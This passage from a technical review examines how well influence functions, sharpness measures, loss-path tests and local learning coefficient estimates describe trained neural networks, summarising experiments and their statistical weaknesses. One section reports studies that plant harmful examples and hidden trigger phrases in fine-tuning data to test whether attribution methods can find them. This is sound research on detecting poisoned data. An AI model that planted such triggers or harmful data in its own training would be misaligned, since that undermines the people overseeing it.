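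The ImageNet test had the least reliable retraining results to compare influence scores with. Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 1.2 million images, chose two test images at random, and retrained after removing each of the 50 most influential training images. Both correlations between the scores and the retraining results were below 0.15. Each retraining lasted two passes through the data, and two more passes with nothing removed lowered the loss on one of the test images by 0.68. A drift that was identical in every run would not affect the correlations, but the retraining results also varied widely, so the low correlations are poor evidence about the scores.

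### Repeating the Iris experiment

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues ran the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. The largest Hessian eigenvalue still grew with both, as Basu and colleagues had found, so higher curvature did not by itself make the estimates worse. Epifano and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to the earlier study's lack of statistical tests.

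However, their experiment was probably easier. They retrained only the last layer after each removal and calculated influence only for that layer's weights. With the earlier layers fixed, training the last layer of an ordinary classifier amounts to logistic regression, for which influence functions work well. Influence functions could therefore pass this test in a network of any depth, even if they failed for the other layers.

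Epifano and colleagues' results on larger networks agree with the earlier ones. On MNIST, with ten repeats, only a small fully connected network had a significant correlation, while LeNet and VGG13 did not. They suspect that the validation procedure is at fault. During retraining on MNIST, the test loss jumped sharply, which suggests that the weights had left the original minimum. One image is also only 1/60,000 of the full MNIST training set, compared with 1/150 for a flower in Iris, so noise can hide its effect much more easily.

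They also object to rank correlation. In two of their experiments it was about 0.85, but the predicted effects closely followed the actual ones in only one. This is a good reason not to use rank correlation to judge predicted effect sizes, but it matters less to a researcher who only wants to know which examples have the largest effects.

Epifano and colleagues conclude that flawed tests cannot show that influence functions fail. Because of the same flaws, nobody had shown that influence functions work in large networks either. The paper does not identify where the procedure fails.

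### Five parts of the gap

Bae and colleagues offered a more specific explanation. They defined a series of problems leading from retraining to the influence estimate, changing one thing at a time, and measured how much the network's outputs changed at each step. The table applies their steps to removing example A from the two-weight model, with damping of 0.5.

| Step | What changes | Predicted change in output | Type of difference |
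|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | Starting point for the comparison | −0.50 | none |
| Warm start | Retraining begins at the trained weights | −0.50 | Different target |
| Proximity | A penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance keeps the weights near their trained values | −0.33 | Different target |
| Non-convergence | A new loss replaces the training loss, chosen so that the trained weights already minimise it | −0.33 | Different target |
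| Linearisation | A linear approximation replaces the network, and a gradient replaces the removed example's loss | −0.20 | Approximation error |
| Solver | Ten LiSSA steps of size 0.5 replace the exact inverse | −0.20 | Approximation error, plus noise if batches are random |

The warm start has no effect here because the model has only one minimum, whereas a neural network has many and the one it reaches depends on where training begins. The non-convergence step has no effect because training had finished. Linearisation has a large effect because A is one of only two examples that determine the model's weight.

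Bae and colleagues ran this analysis on fully connected networks, an autoencoder, several image classifiers and a two-layer language model, removing 20 random training examples one at a time. The first three steps accounted for most of the discrepancy in every neural network, and in most of them linearisation and solver error together were at least ten times smaller. In the language model, which they trained for only ten epochs, non-convergence was the largest part.

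Only the solver term contains curvature noise by definition, and part of that term is bias from stopping early. But the measured warm-start gap probably also includes noise from retraining. Bae and colleagues compared individual runs that shared the same starting weights, but removing an example can still change the course of training by chance. Averaging over many runs would separate this randomness from the systematic difference between the two targets.

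In further tests on MNIST, wider networks had less linearisation error, as theory predicts. Depth had no strong effect, contrary to what Basu and colleagues found. More damping reduced solver and linearisation errors but widened the proximity gap, so the calculation became more accurate while its target moved further from the result of retraining. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linearisation error.

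Damping also explained why Koh and Liang's software had given more accurate results with LiSSA than with conjugate gradients. Bae and colleagues found that the software used different damping for the two solvers, so the comparison had not isolated the effect of the solver.

### What do practical influence functions approximate?

The first three steps define the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the weights w that minimise

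(1/n) Σᵢ D(fᵢ(w), fᵢ(wₛ)) − (1/n) ℓ(z, w) + (λ/2) ‖w − wₛ‖²

Here wₛ denotes the trained weights, fᵢ is the network's output on training example i, and z is the example to remove. The first term penalises changes in the network's predictions, the second rewards a higher loss on z, and the third penalises changes in the weights.

D is the Bregman divergence, which is the loss at the new output minus a straight-line extrapolation of the loss from the old output. For half the squared error, D is half the squared distance between the new and old predictions and doesn't depend on the training label. For cross-entropy, minimising D has the same effect as training the network on its own earlier predictions. Without the second term, the trained weights would therefore be optimal even if training had stopped early.

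Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with three references on MNIST. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The scores approximate the PBRF much better than they approximate either kind of retraining. The near-zero correlations in the first column are weaker evidence than they look, because random examples mostly have small effects, which are easy to miss in a single retraining run. Later studies that averaged over many runs found clear positive correlations. Li and colleagues, for example, found a correlation of about 0.4 for LoRIF over 50 seeds.

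The PBRF describes a small adjustment to a finished model under penalties that the researcher chose. Close agreement with it shows that the solver and the linear approximation work, but not that the result predicts what retraining would do. A researcher needs that prediction to know whether deleting a document would remove a behaviour.

The two can differ even without damping or a complicated network. Suppose training of the two-weight model stops at w₁ = 0.8 instead of 1. Continuing to train without A would take w₁ to 0.5, a change of −0.3. That change is the sum of −0.5 from removing A and +0.2 from the extra training. The PBRF excludes the extra training, as Bae and colleagues intended, but it gives −0.7 instead of −0.5 because A has a larger gradient at the weights where training stopped.

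Bae and colleagues reply that common uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not need exact leave-one-out effects. They also argue that retraining is a poor standard for models that have not finished training, because it includes the effect of extra training, which they consider a nuisance. This defence works for explaining the state of a particular trained model. It is weaker for recommending which data to delete before the next training run, because that decision depends on what retraining does.

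### Do high scores find the right fine-tuning data?

Retraining a large language model for every example usually takes too much compute, so researchers often test whether the highest-ranked examples are the ones that should matter. This measures retrieval, which is easier to check than the size of an effect, but researchers must know in advance which examples should rank highest.

Grosse and colleagues found that training sequences lost nearly all their influence when their key phrases came in the opposite order from the query. Separate fine-tuning experiments supported this early finding, as models trained on statements of the form "A is B" usually failed to learn "B is A".

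Later tests were less favourable. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues (not the group that developed LoRIF) fine-tuned the chat models Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion weights. In one task, they mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on a mixture raised its rate of harmful responses from 0.2 to 90 percent, while harmless examples alone had almost no effect, so the harmful examples mattered as a group.

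They then checked how often each method ranked a harmful example first for a harmful response. DataInf is a fast approximation to the inverse Hessian. Representation similarity compares the model's internal activations and uses no gradients. The table gives the results for Llama 2.

| Harmful share of the data | Gradient similarity | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
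| 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

In the last row, random choice would succeed 8 percent of the time. Random noise alone should not push a method far below that, so the success rates of 0.1 and 0.3 percent suggest a systematic preference for certain harmless examples. This may have happened because a few examples with very large gradients ranked highly for every query.

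Representation similarity also did better than influence methods at finding training examples of the same class or with the same hidden trigger phrase. Influence methods did well in some of these tests, ranking an arithmetic problem of the right type first in 94 to 99 percent of cases. But with five different triggers, they succeeded in only 16 to 43 percent, compared with at least 95 percent for representation similarity.

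Li and colleagues give three explanations. The inverse may have contained errors, fine-tuning may not have converged, and changes in weights may be only weakly linked to changes in behaviour, which they consider the most fundamental problem. In most tests, LiSSA's results were almost identical to those of plain gradient similarity. This suggests that the inverse hardly changed the gradients, as with Yao and colleagues' 32-example Fisher. The study is therefore only weak evidence about influence functions with accurate curvature.

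The tests also favour representation similarity, because they count an example as influential if it belongs to the same category as the query. A method that compares meanings should find such examples whether or not they caused the response. Even so, for Mistral with 8 percent harmful data, representation similarity ranked a harmful example first 96 percent of the time but placed only 16 percent of the harmful examples among its top results.

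Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, propose that averaging scores over all layers caused some of the poor results. A training example that scores 10, 0.1 and 0.1 in three layers has a higher average than one that scores 1 in all three, although the second ranks higher in two of the layers. Vitel and Chhabra therefore combined ranks or votes instead of raw scores.

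They added noise to the training data for eight language-understanding tasks, removed the 30 percent of examples that each method judged most harmful, and retrained with ten seeds. Across models with up to 7 billion weights, middle attention layers gave better results than the first or last layers, and combining scores by ranks or votes often worked better than averaging them. These results only indirectly answer Li and colleagues, because filtering noisy data is a different task. Combining scores by ranks or votes also does not follow the influence formula, which adds up the contributions of all the weights, so better filtering does not mean more accurate influence estimates.

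### Removing a grammatical pattern or fact before pretraining

Sindlinger and colleagues' *Under the Influence*, from November 2026, is the most careful retrieval test on pretraining data. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each grammatical pattern, they trained one model on all the text and another on that text without the sentences containing the pattern. They did the same for facts, removing sentences that mentioned both entities in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one.

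They kept only the questions that the full model answered correctly and the filtered model got wrong. Each grammar question was a choice between a correct and an incorrect sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They subtracted each training sentence's influence on the incorrect version from its influence on the correct one, which should isolate the grammatical pattern by removing the effect of everything the two versions share.

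They tested three methods on compressed gradients: plain gradient similarity, TrackStar (which uses a form of the empirical Fisher), and K-FAC. The baseline was BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. The table shows the percentage of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contained the removed pattern, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

| Pattern | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
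|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are" with a quantifier, as in "There are few cars" | 77% | 78% | 86% | Lower than K-FAC |
| Negative polarity items, such as "anymore" | 35% | 45% | 51% | Lower than K-FAC |
| Word order in questions, as in "Which girls ran?" | 37% | 15% | 50% | About the same as K-FAC |
| Reflexives, such as "himself" | 12% | 20% | 30% | 100% |

For facts, TrackStar had the best recovery rate, at 35 percent with the same training text and 26 percent with Wikipedia. BM25 did worse, but the subtraction puts it at a disadvantage. When it compares "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany", it can match only the country names. BM25 improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

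Earlier studies found word matching hard to beat. Chang and colleagues found that BM25, a word-matching method, retrieved sentences supporting a fact better than the influence method TrackStar did. Akyürek and colleagues found that BM25 also beat a gradient method and text embeddings after fine-tuning. Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion weights and found supporting documents among the top 500 for only 30 to 55 percent of facts.

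Most of the sentences that lacked the target pattern were still relevant. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" could help the model without containing a reflexive. In the Wikipedia experiment with K-FAC, 66 percent of the top sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, and 19 percent mentioned both. About 22 percent of the top sentences were fragments without a main verb, such as a place and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues think these fragments ranked highly because rescaling every gradient to the same length gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

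Many of the successes came from repeated words. Among the recovered sentences with reflexives, 96 percent contained the same reflexive as the question. This weakens the evidence that influence functions find training data for an abstract rule, although the scores could still be correct, since the model may have learned each word separately. Subtracting the incorrect sentence was also essential for reflexives and negative polarity items, and an ordinary attribution study has no matched pair of correct and incorrect sentences.

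Training randomness affects this experiment too. Each comparison used one full model and one filtered model, with the same starting weights but different data orders. When the supporting sentences were removed, the 5.6-billion-token model's answers went from right to wrong for 52 facts, but from wrong to right for 30. With Wikipedia the numbers were 261 and 158. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that filtering sometimes helped by removing wrong answers that had competed with the right one. If most of the wrong-to-right changes were instead due to chance, a similar number of the facts in the test may not have depended on the removed sentences, and the low recovery rates for facts would be partly due to a poor test set. The problem is much smaller for "there are" sentences, where 69 questions changed in the expected direction and only one in the other.

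Methods with similar recovery rates can also rank training sentences very differently. In a check with 16 questions per pattern, two ways of applying K-FAC had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75, yet their recovery rates differed by at most 6 percentage points. The rate doesn't change when one sentence in the top ten is replaced by another containing the same pattern. A study that names individual training sentences therefore needs a stricter test, such as removing those sentences and retraining with several seeds.

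## Can sharpness tell one basin from another?

Sharpness cannot show whether two networks lie in the same basin. It describes the loss around one set of weights, and a basin can contain both sharp and flat points. Sharpness estimates also contain noise and bias, and rescaling a network can change its sharpness without changing its function. A more direct test is to measure the loss along a path from one network to the other.

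### Three measures and how their estimates err

Common measures of sharpness include the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, its trace, and the worst-case loss rise, which is the largest increase in loss from any weight change of length ρ or less. At a minimum of the loss, and for small ρ, the worst-case rise is about ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue. Adding independent noise with standard deviation ρ to every weight raises the loss by about ρ²/2 times the trace on average.

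*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) points out that if training stopped short of a minimum, the worst-case rise at small ρ depends more on the slope of the loss than on its curvature. In the two-weight model with ρ = 0.1, the worst-case rise is 0.01 at the minimum but 0.05 if training stopped at w₁ = 0.8, although the Hessian is the same at both points. The average rise does not change, because the slope raises the loss in one direction as much as it lowers it in the opposite one.

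When a Hessian is estimated from a sample of data, its largest eigenvalue is too high on average, even if every entry is unbiased, because the largest eigenvalue is a convex function of the matrix. The estimate's curvature along the true top eigenvector is right on average, and its largest eigenvalue is never below that curvature.

The size of the bias depends on how many directions have curvature close to the largest. Suppose a linear model has four training examples, each with input (2, 0) or (0, 2) with equal probability. The population curvature is 2 in both directions, but the larger of the two sample curvatures averages 2.75. If the second kind of input is (0, 0.5) instead, the first direction nearly always has the larger sample curvature, and the average is 2.02, close to the true value of 2. A large network has many directions with curvature close to the largest, which is one reason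 measured eigenvalues tend to fall as the sample grows.

This bias can make two equally sharp networks look different. If two networks both had a true largest eigenvalue s of 100, but noise scales σ of 20 and 80, the outlier formula s + σ²/s gives measured values of 104 and 164. The second would look 58 percent sharper only because the curvature varies more across its training examples.

Estimates of the worst-case rise can be too low or too high. Researchers usually search for the worst change by gradient ascent, and an unfinished search gives too low a value. Andriushchenko and colleagues used a version with no hand-tuned step size and found that 20 steps were typically enough. They also ran the search separately on batches of 256 examples and averaged the results. This average is at least as large as the worst-case rise on all the data, again because a maximum is convex. But the batch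 size is part of the definition here, so the difference is an error only if a study compares values from different batch sizes.

The trace has no such bias, because averaging over samples or probes leaves it unchanged. Its main difficulty is the variance of the random-probe estimate vᵀHv, known as Hutchinson's method. If the entries of v are independent standard Gaussians, then in the eigenvector basis

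vᵀHv = Σ μᵢgᵢ²

where each gᵢ is also a standard Gaussian. Each gᵢ² has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the estimate has the right mean and a variance of 2Σμᵢ². This equals 2‖H‖², where ‖H‖ is here the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The variance depends on the squared eigenvalues, so a single outlier has far more weight in the variance than in the trace. The table shows this for a matrix with one eigenvalue of 100 and a million bulk eigenvalues.

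| Bulk eigenvalues | Trace | Relative error, 1 probe | Relative error, 100 probes | Probes for a 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.001 | 1,100 | 13% | 1.3% | 165 |
| All 0.0001 | 200 | 71% | 7.1% | 5,000 |
| All 0.00001 | 110 | 129% | 13% | 16,500 |
| Half 0.1, half −0.1 | 100 | 200% | 20% | 40,000 |

In the first row, the bulk supplies 91 percent of the trace but only 0.01 percent of the variance. Finding the outlier with Lanczos iteration and probing only the rest of the matrix would cut the error of a single-probe estimate to about 0.1 percent. That would help less in the last row, where positive and negative bulk eigenvalues cancel in the trace but not in the variance. Using probes with entries of 1 and −1 also reduces the noise, because the diagonal of H then contributes no variance. For the matrix with 2s on the diagonal and 1s off it, a single-probe estimate has a standard deviation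 of 2 with these probes, compared with 4.5 with Gaussian probes.

### Rescaling changes sharpness but not the function

Two networks that compute the same function can differ in sharpness, even when sharpness is estimated perfectly. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows this by rescaling the weights of networks with rectified units. Multiplying the weights into a layer by a positive number α and dividing the weights out of it by α leaves the function unchanged, but divides the curvature along the first set of weights by α² and multiplies the curvature along the second set by α².

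The smallest example has one rectified unit, with input weight w₁ and output weight w₂. Suppose the input is always 1, the target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Any positive weights with w₁w₂ = 1 fit perfectly, and the Hessian there has eigenvalues w₁² + w₂² and 0.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Worst-case rise, ρ = 0.1 | Largest eigenvalue, adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
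| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.011 | 2 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 2 |

The worst-case rise is so large in the second row because a change of 0.1 can set w₂ to zero, which switches the network off. Dinh and colleagues prove that every minimum with a nonzero Hessian in such a network has an equivalent minimum whose largest eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once, so considering the other eigenvalues as well does not solve the problem. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar construction for a version of the worst-case rise restricted to a random subspace.

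Ordinary training might never produce weights as unbalanced as these, but normalisation layers create a second symmetry, and ordinary training does change the weights along it. In a fully scale-invariant network, multiplying all the weights by c leaves the outputs unchanged and divides every Hessian eigenvalue by c². Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, prove that two schedules of learning rate and weight decay can produce the same function at every training step while the weights grow to very different sizes. In their experiments, measures based on the size of the weights rose by many orders of magnitude while test error barely changed.

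Adaptive sharpness is the most common response to the rescaling problem. It lets each weight change in proportion to its size, so a weight of 10 can move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. For small changes, this amounts to multiplying each Hessian entry by the sizes of its two weights. In the example, all four entries become 1 regardless of the scaling, so the largest eigenvalue is always 2.

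Adaptive sharpness still depends on how confident a classifier is. Suppose a two-class model with a single weight classifies every example correctly, each with a raw score of 4. Doubling the weight changes no classification but reduces the adaptive curvature of the cross-entropy loss from 0.28 to 0.02. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also tested a version that first rescales each example's outputs to a standard spread.

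A practical shortcut for computing a sharpness measure can change even when the measure itself does not. Relative flatness, another scale-invariant measure, combines the last layer's curvature with the size of its weights. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes neither the predicted probabilities nor relative flatness. But *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that this shift does change a widely used upper bound on relative flatness, and can make it grow without limit. With one feature and two classes, the weights (1, −1) and (2, 0) give the same probabilities, but the bound is twice as large for the second pair. Opazo also proves that the standard convention of setting one class's weights to zero doubles the bound on average compared with centred weights.

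The discrepancy was much smaller in five image classifiers whose weights were not altered after training. The bound started about 10 percent above its centred value and moved towards it during training. The problem is more serious when researchers use the bound to control training. Opazo took 45 pairs of networks with identical predictions, shifted one network in each pair to make its bound 100 times larger, and trained both for one step with the bound as part of the objective. The two networks' predictions then differed in every pair, but they stayed aligned when the objective used a centred version of the bound. An experiment that uses the uncentred bound to test whether flatness causes generalisation may therefore measure an effect of how the weights were stored.

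### Does sharpness predict generalisation?

Researchers compare solutions by sharpness mainly because of the idea that flat minima generalise better. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested candidate measures by checking whether they ranked networks in the same order as the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test performance. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. According to *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Metric Learning* (2020), the study covered more than 10,000 convolutional networks and 40 measures.

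Sharpness did well on small image data sets in that study. Dziugaite and colleagues later argued that the study's protocol could hide cases where a measure fails. Andriushchenko and colleagues note this criticism and test adaptive sharpness more widely, always comparing networks with the same architecture and training set. In the table, a positive tau means that flatter networks had lower test error.

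| Networks | Number | Relation between sharpness and test error |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 56 | Near zero or negative |
| CLIP image models fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | No useful prediction on ImageNet, negative on altered image sets |
| BERT fine-tuned on language inference | 50 | Tau of at most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | up to 200 | Strongly positive among networks with the same data augmentation, but 0.30 or −0.36 overall, depending on the version |
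| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | up to 200 | As low as −0.68 |

Noise in the sharpness estimates would pull these correlations towards zero, as retraining noise does to the linear datamodeling score. Noise could therefore help explain the BERT result, but not a tau of −0.68. For 50 unrelated pairs of values, tau has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the BERT result rules out a strong relation between the measured sharpness and test error. The error rates varied enough for such a relation to show, ranging from 45 to 95 percent on one set of deliberately misleading sentences.

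The learning rate explains part of the pattern. Networks trained with larger learning rates tended to be flatter. Large rates can help when training from scratch, but in fine-tuning they can destroy useful features from pretraining. Flatness would then correlate with better results when training from scratch and worse results in fine-tuning, without causing either.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also give a simple model in which the right measure depends on the data. Each coefficient of a linear regression is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value. Average-case sharpness is a good guide when only a few true coefficients are nonzero, while worst-case sharpness suits problems where many coefficients matter about equally. Even when average-case sharpness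 was the right measure, tau was only about 0.8.

### Newer evidence for and against

Zhang and Louis asked how much a measure varies among networks that perform equally well. They trained three architectures on two image data sets with different learning rates, optimisers, stopping rules and random seeds, then compared pairs whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point. The typical difference within a pair was a factor of 1.5 for a flatness measure based on how much random noise the weights can tolerate, 1.3 for a version that scales the noise to the weights, and 2.9 for the path norm, which sums the products of squared weights along paths through the network.

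Flatness was therefore among the less fragile measures, although the study did not report the Hessian's largest eigenvalue or trace. A stable measure is not necessarily useful. The number of weights, for example, is constant within an architecture, so it cannot show which of two trained networks with that architecture is better.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that better networks were often sharper. They trained image classifiers with and without common forms of regularisation, using ten matched seeds for each. One form was sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which at each step reduces the loss at a nearby point chosen for its high loss. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The Fisher-Rao norm is another scale-invariant measure, and higher values of either measure mean a sharper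 solution. The training accuracies are calculated from the reported test accuracies and the gaps between training and test accuracy.

| Training | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Fisher-Rao norm | Relative flatness measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 72.0% | 100% | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 100% | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 100% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Data augmentation | 88.6% | 99% | 3.9 | 2,903 |
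| Data augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 98% | 5.6 | 4,971 |

Mason-Williams and colleagues argue that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. In a supporting experiment, they trained small networks to separate two rings of points. Moving the rings closer together made the solutions sharper, although every network still classified all the test points correctly.

The CIFAR-10 results are good evidence against treating flatness as a sign of quality, but they may have a simpler explanation. Curvature shrinks as a classifier's predicted probabilities for its training labels approach 1, and these probabilities were probably higher in the networks trained without augmentation. In a two-class network, the curvature factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class, is nearly 50 times larger at p = 0.95 than at p = 0.999. On TinyImageNet, a harder image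 set, the network with augmentation reached only about 71 percent training accuracy. Its Fisher-Rao norm was 54 times that of the unregularised network, but its test accuracy was only half a point higher. SAM alone raised test accuracy by more than three points and slightly lowered the norm. Comparing networks at the same training loss would help separate the effect of the function's complexity from that of confidence in the training labels.

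Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, report a positive result with a measure of how uneven the eigenvalues are. They divide each eigenvalue of a layer's Hessian by the trace, so that the resulting shares pᵢ add up to 1, and compute

Rényi sharpness = −log(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

The order α sets how much weight the largest eigenvalues get. If d eigenvalues are all equal, the measure is −log d, and if only one is nonzero, it is 0. Rescaling a layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same factor, and dividing by the trace cancels that factor.

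Across several image classifiers, Rényi sharpness correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap than the trace, the Fisher-Rao norm or the worst-case rise did. But Zhang and colleagues plotted the order α that gave the highest correlation, and choosing the best of several noisy values overstates the result. They also searched over the radius ρ for the worst-case measures, which gave those measures some of the same advantage. In 1,451 of 1,630 cases, the best α matched what they expected from the shape of the spectrum. A stronger test would fix α in advance, at the recommended 0.5 or 1.5, and apply it to new networks.

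Unevenness is also very sensitive to sampling noise. In the earlier example where 1,000 samples turn 100,000 curvatures of 1 into 1,000 curvatures near 100, Rényi sharpness rises from −11.5 to about −6.9, although the trace stays correct. Networks of the same size measured on the same number of examples may have similar biases, so their ranking could still be correct even though the values do not describe the population Hessian.

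### Testing for a shared basin directly

Even a perfect predictor of generalisation would not show whether two networks share a basin. The rescaled networks (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have very different sharpness, but they are in the same basin because a path of zero loss connects them, along which w₁ rises from 1 to 10 while w₂ falls to keep their product at 1.

Equally sharp networks can also lie in different basins. Suppose a network with two rectified units learns to output the absolute value of an input that is 1 or −1 equally often. One unit responds to positive inputs and the other to negative ones. Swapping the units leaves the function and the Hessian eigenvalues unchanged. But any path between the two arrangements must take each unit's input weight through zero. When one unit's weight is zero, only the other can respond to the input, and it can fit only one of the two inputs, so the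 loss reaches at least 0.25.

The usual first test is to measure the loss along the straight line between two sets of weights. The peak above the two ends is called the barrier.

| Pair of networks | Sharpness | Barrier on the straight line | Lowest possible barrier on any path |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) | Different | 2.05 | 0 |
| Two units and their swapped copy | Equal | 0.50 | 0.25 |
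| The same pair with a spare third unit | Equal | 0.50 | 0 |

A low barrier on the straight line between two networks shows that they share a basin. They may also share one when the barrier is high, because a curved path can avoid the high loss on the line, as in the first row. Researchers can reduce the risk of missing a shared basin by matching the scales and order of the networks' units before drawing the line, or by training a curved path to keep its loss low.

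The third row shows why large networks may have fewer separate basins than small ones. A spare unit with an outgoing weight of zero can copy the first unit's incoming weights without changing the output. The first unit's outgoing weight can then shift gradually to the spare, again without changing the output. In the same way, the first unit can then replace the second, and the second can replace the spare, so the two original units swap places while the loss stays at zero. Failing to find such a path is only weak evidence of separate basins, because the search may have missed it.

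Estimation noise also affects path tests much less than it affects sharpness. The loss at each point is an average over examples, so computing it requires no search over millions of directions and no matrix inversion. If the difference in loss between a point on the path and an endpoint has a standard deviation of 0.5 across examples, the average difference over 10,000 examples has a standard error of about 0.005. Taking the highest loss among many points biases the estimated barrier slightly upward, and spacing the points too widely can miss a narrow barrier.

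The answer still depends on how much extra loss counts as leaving the basin, and on which data the loss is measured on. In the second row of the table, the two arrangements are separate if the limit on extra loss is 0.1 but connected if it is 0.3. A path along which the loss stays low on the training set can also cross a barrier on new data, so a claim about basins needs to include both the loss limit and the data set.

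## Does sampling weights near the trained ones avoid the problem?

Sampling avoids only part of the problem. Methods that sample weights around a trained solution don't need to invert a curvature matrix, and they can detect features of a basin that second derivatives miss. But their results depend heavily on how far the sampler can move from that solution and how long it runs. Directions with little curvature, which make a Hessian hard to invert, also take the longest to sample.

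### Basins that look flat to second order

The Hessian describes only the quadratic part of the loss. The table compares three losses that all have a minimum at (0, 0). Each loss depends on two weights, u and v, and both weights range from −1 to 1.

| Loss | Hessian eigenvalues at (0, 0) | Share of weights with loss below 0.01 | Share with loss below 0.0001 | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 2 and 2 | 0.79% | 0.0079% | 1 |
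| u² | 2 and 0 | 10% | 1% | 1/2 |
| u²v² | 0 and 0 | 33% | 5.6% | 1/2 |

The loss u²v² is zero on the two axes and positive everywhere else, but its Hessian at (0, 0) is zero, as it would be for a constant loss. At (0, 0.5), which is also a minimum, the curvature along u is 0.5, so the Hessian depends on where training stopped.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how the volume V of nearby low-loss weights shrinks with the allowed excess loss ε. For small ε,

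V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here λ is the LLC, not damping, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. For u², reducing ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the volume tenfold, so λ is 1/2. Half the number of nonzero Hessian eigenvalues gives the correct LLC for the first two losses in the table, but gives 0 instead of 1/2 for u²v². That loss has a multiplicity of 2, and the extra logarithm makes its volume shrink only 5.9-fold between the two columns. This factor approaches 10 very slowly as ε gets smaller, so measurements at a practical scale can differ from the limit.

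Unlike the usual sharpness measures, the LLC stays the same under smooth, invertible changes of the weights' coordinates. In Bayesian theory, if two basins fit the training data equally well, the one with the lower LLC becomes more probable as the data set grows. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the LLC to compare a general solution that transformers learn early with the specialised one that later replaces it.

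### How the sampler estimates the LLC

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) starts at the trained weights w* and repeats a noisy training step:

w ← w − (η/2) [nβ ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise

The loss gradient, computed on a random batch, moves the weights downhill. The term with γ pulls them back towards w*, and Gaussian noise of variance η shakes each weight. With small steps and a long enough run, the sampler visits weights with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − γ‖w − w*‖²/2). The estimate is then

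LLC ≈ nβ × (average loss over the samples − loss at w*)

For the loss u² with no pull, the sampled values of u have variance 1/(2nβ). The average excess loss is therefore 1/(2nβ), and the estimate is 1/2.

Sampling requires choosing the inverse temperature nβ, the pull γ, the step size η, the batch size, the number of chains (independent runs), the number of draws from each, and how many early steps to discard. Changing the inverse temperature or the pull changes the distribution being sampled. The other settings determine how accurately the chains sample it.

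For a quadratic loss, perfect sampling gives ½ Σ μ/(μ + γ/(nβ)), summed over the Hessian eigenvalues μ. This is half the effective dimension that determines the size of a random projection, with γ/(nβ) as the damping. The table applies the formula to the earlier matrix with 1,110 nonzero eigenvalues, using nβ = 30.

| Pull γ | Equivalent damping γ/(nβ) | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 3 |
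| 3 | 0.1 | 35 |
| 0.03 | 0.001 | 305 |
| none | 0 | 555 (true value) |

LLC estimates for trained networks are similarly sensitive to the sampler settings. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) estimated the LLC of one fixed network while varying only the sampler. The estimates varied by orders of magnitude and had a log-linear relationship with γ. More draws would not remove this dependence. Cullen and colleagues conclude that LLC estimates are comparable only when the sampler settings stay the same.

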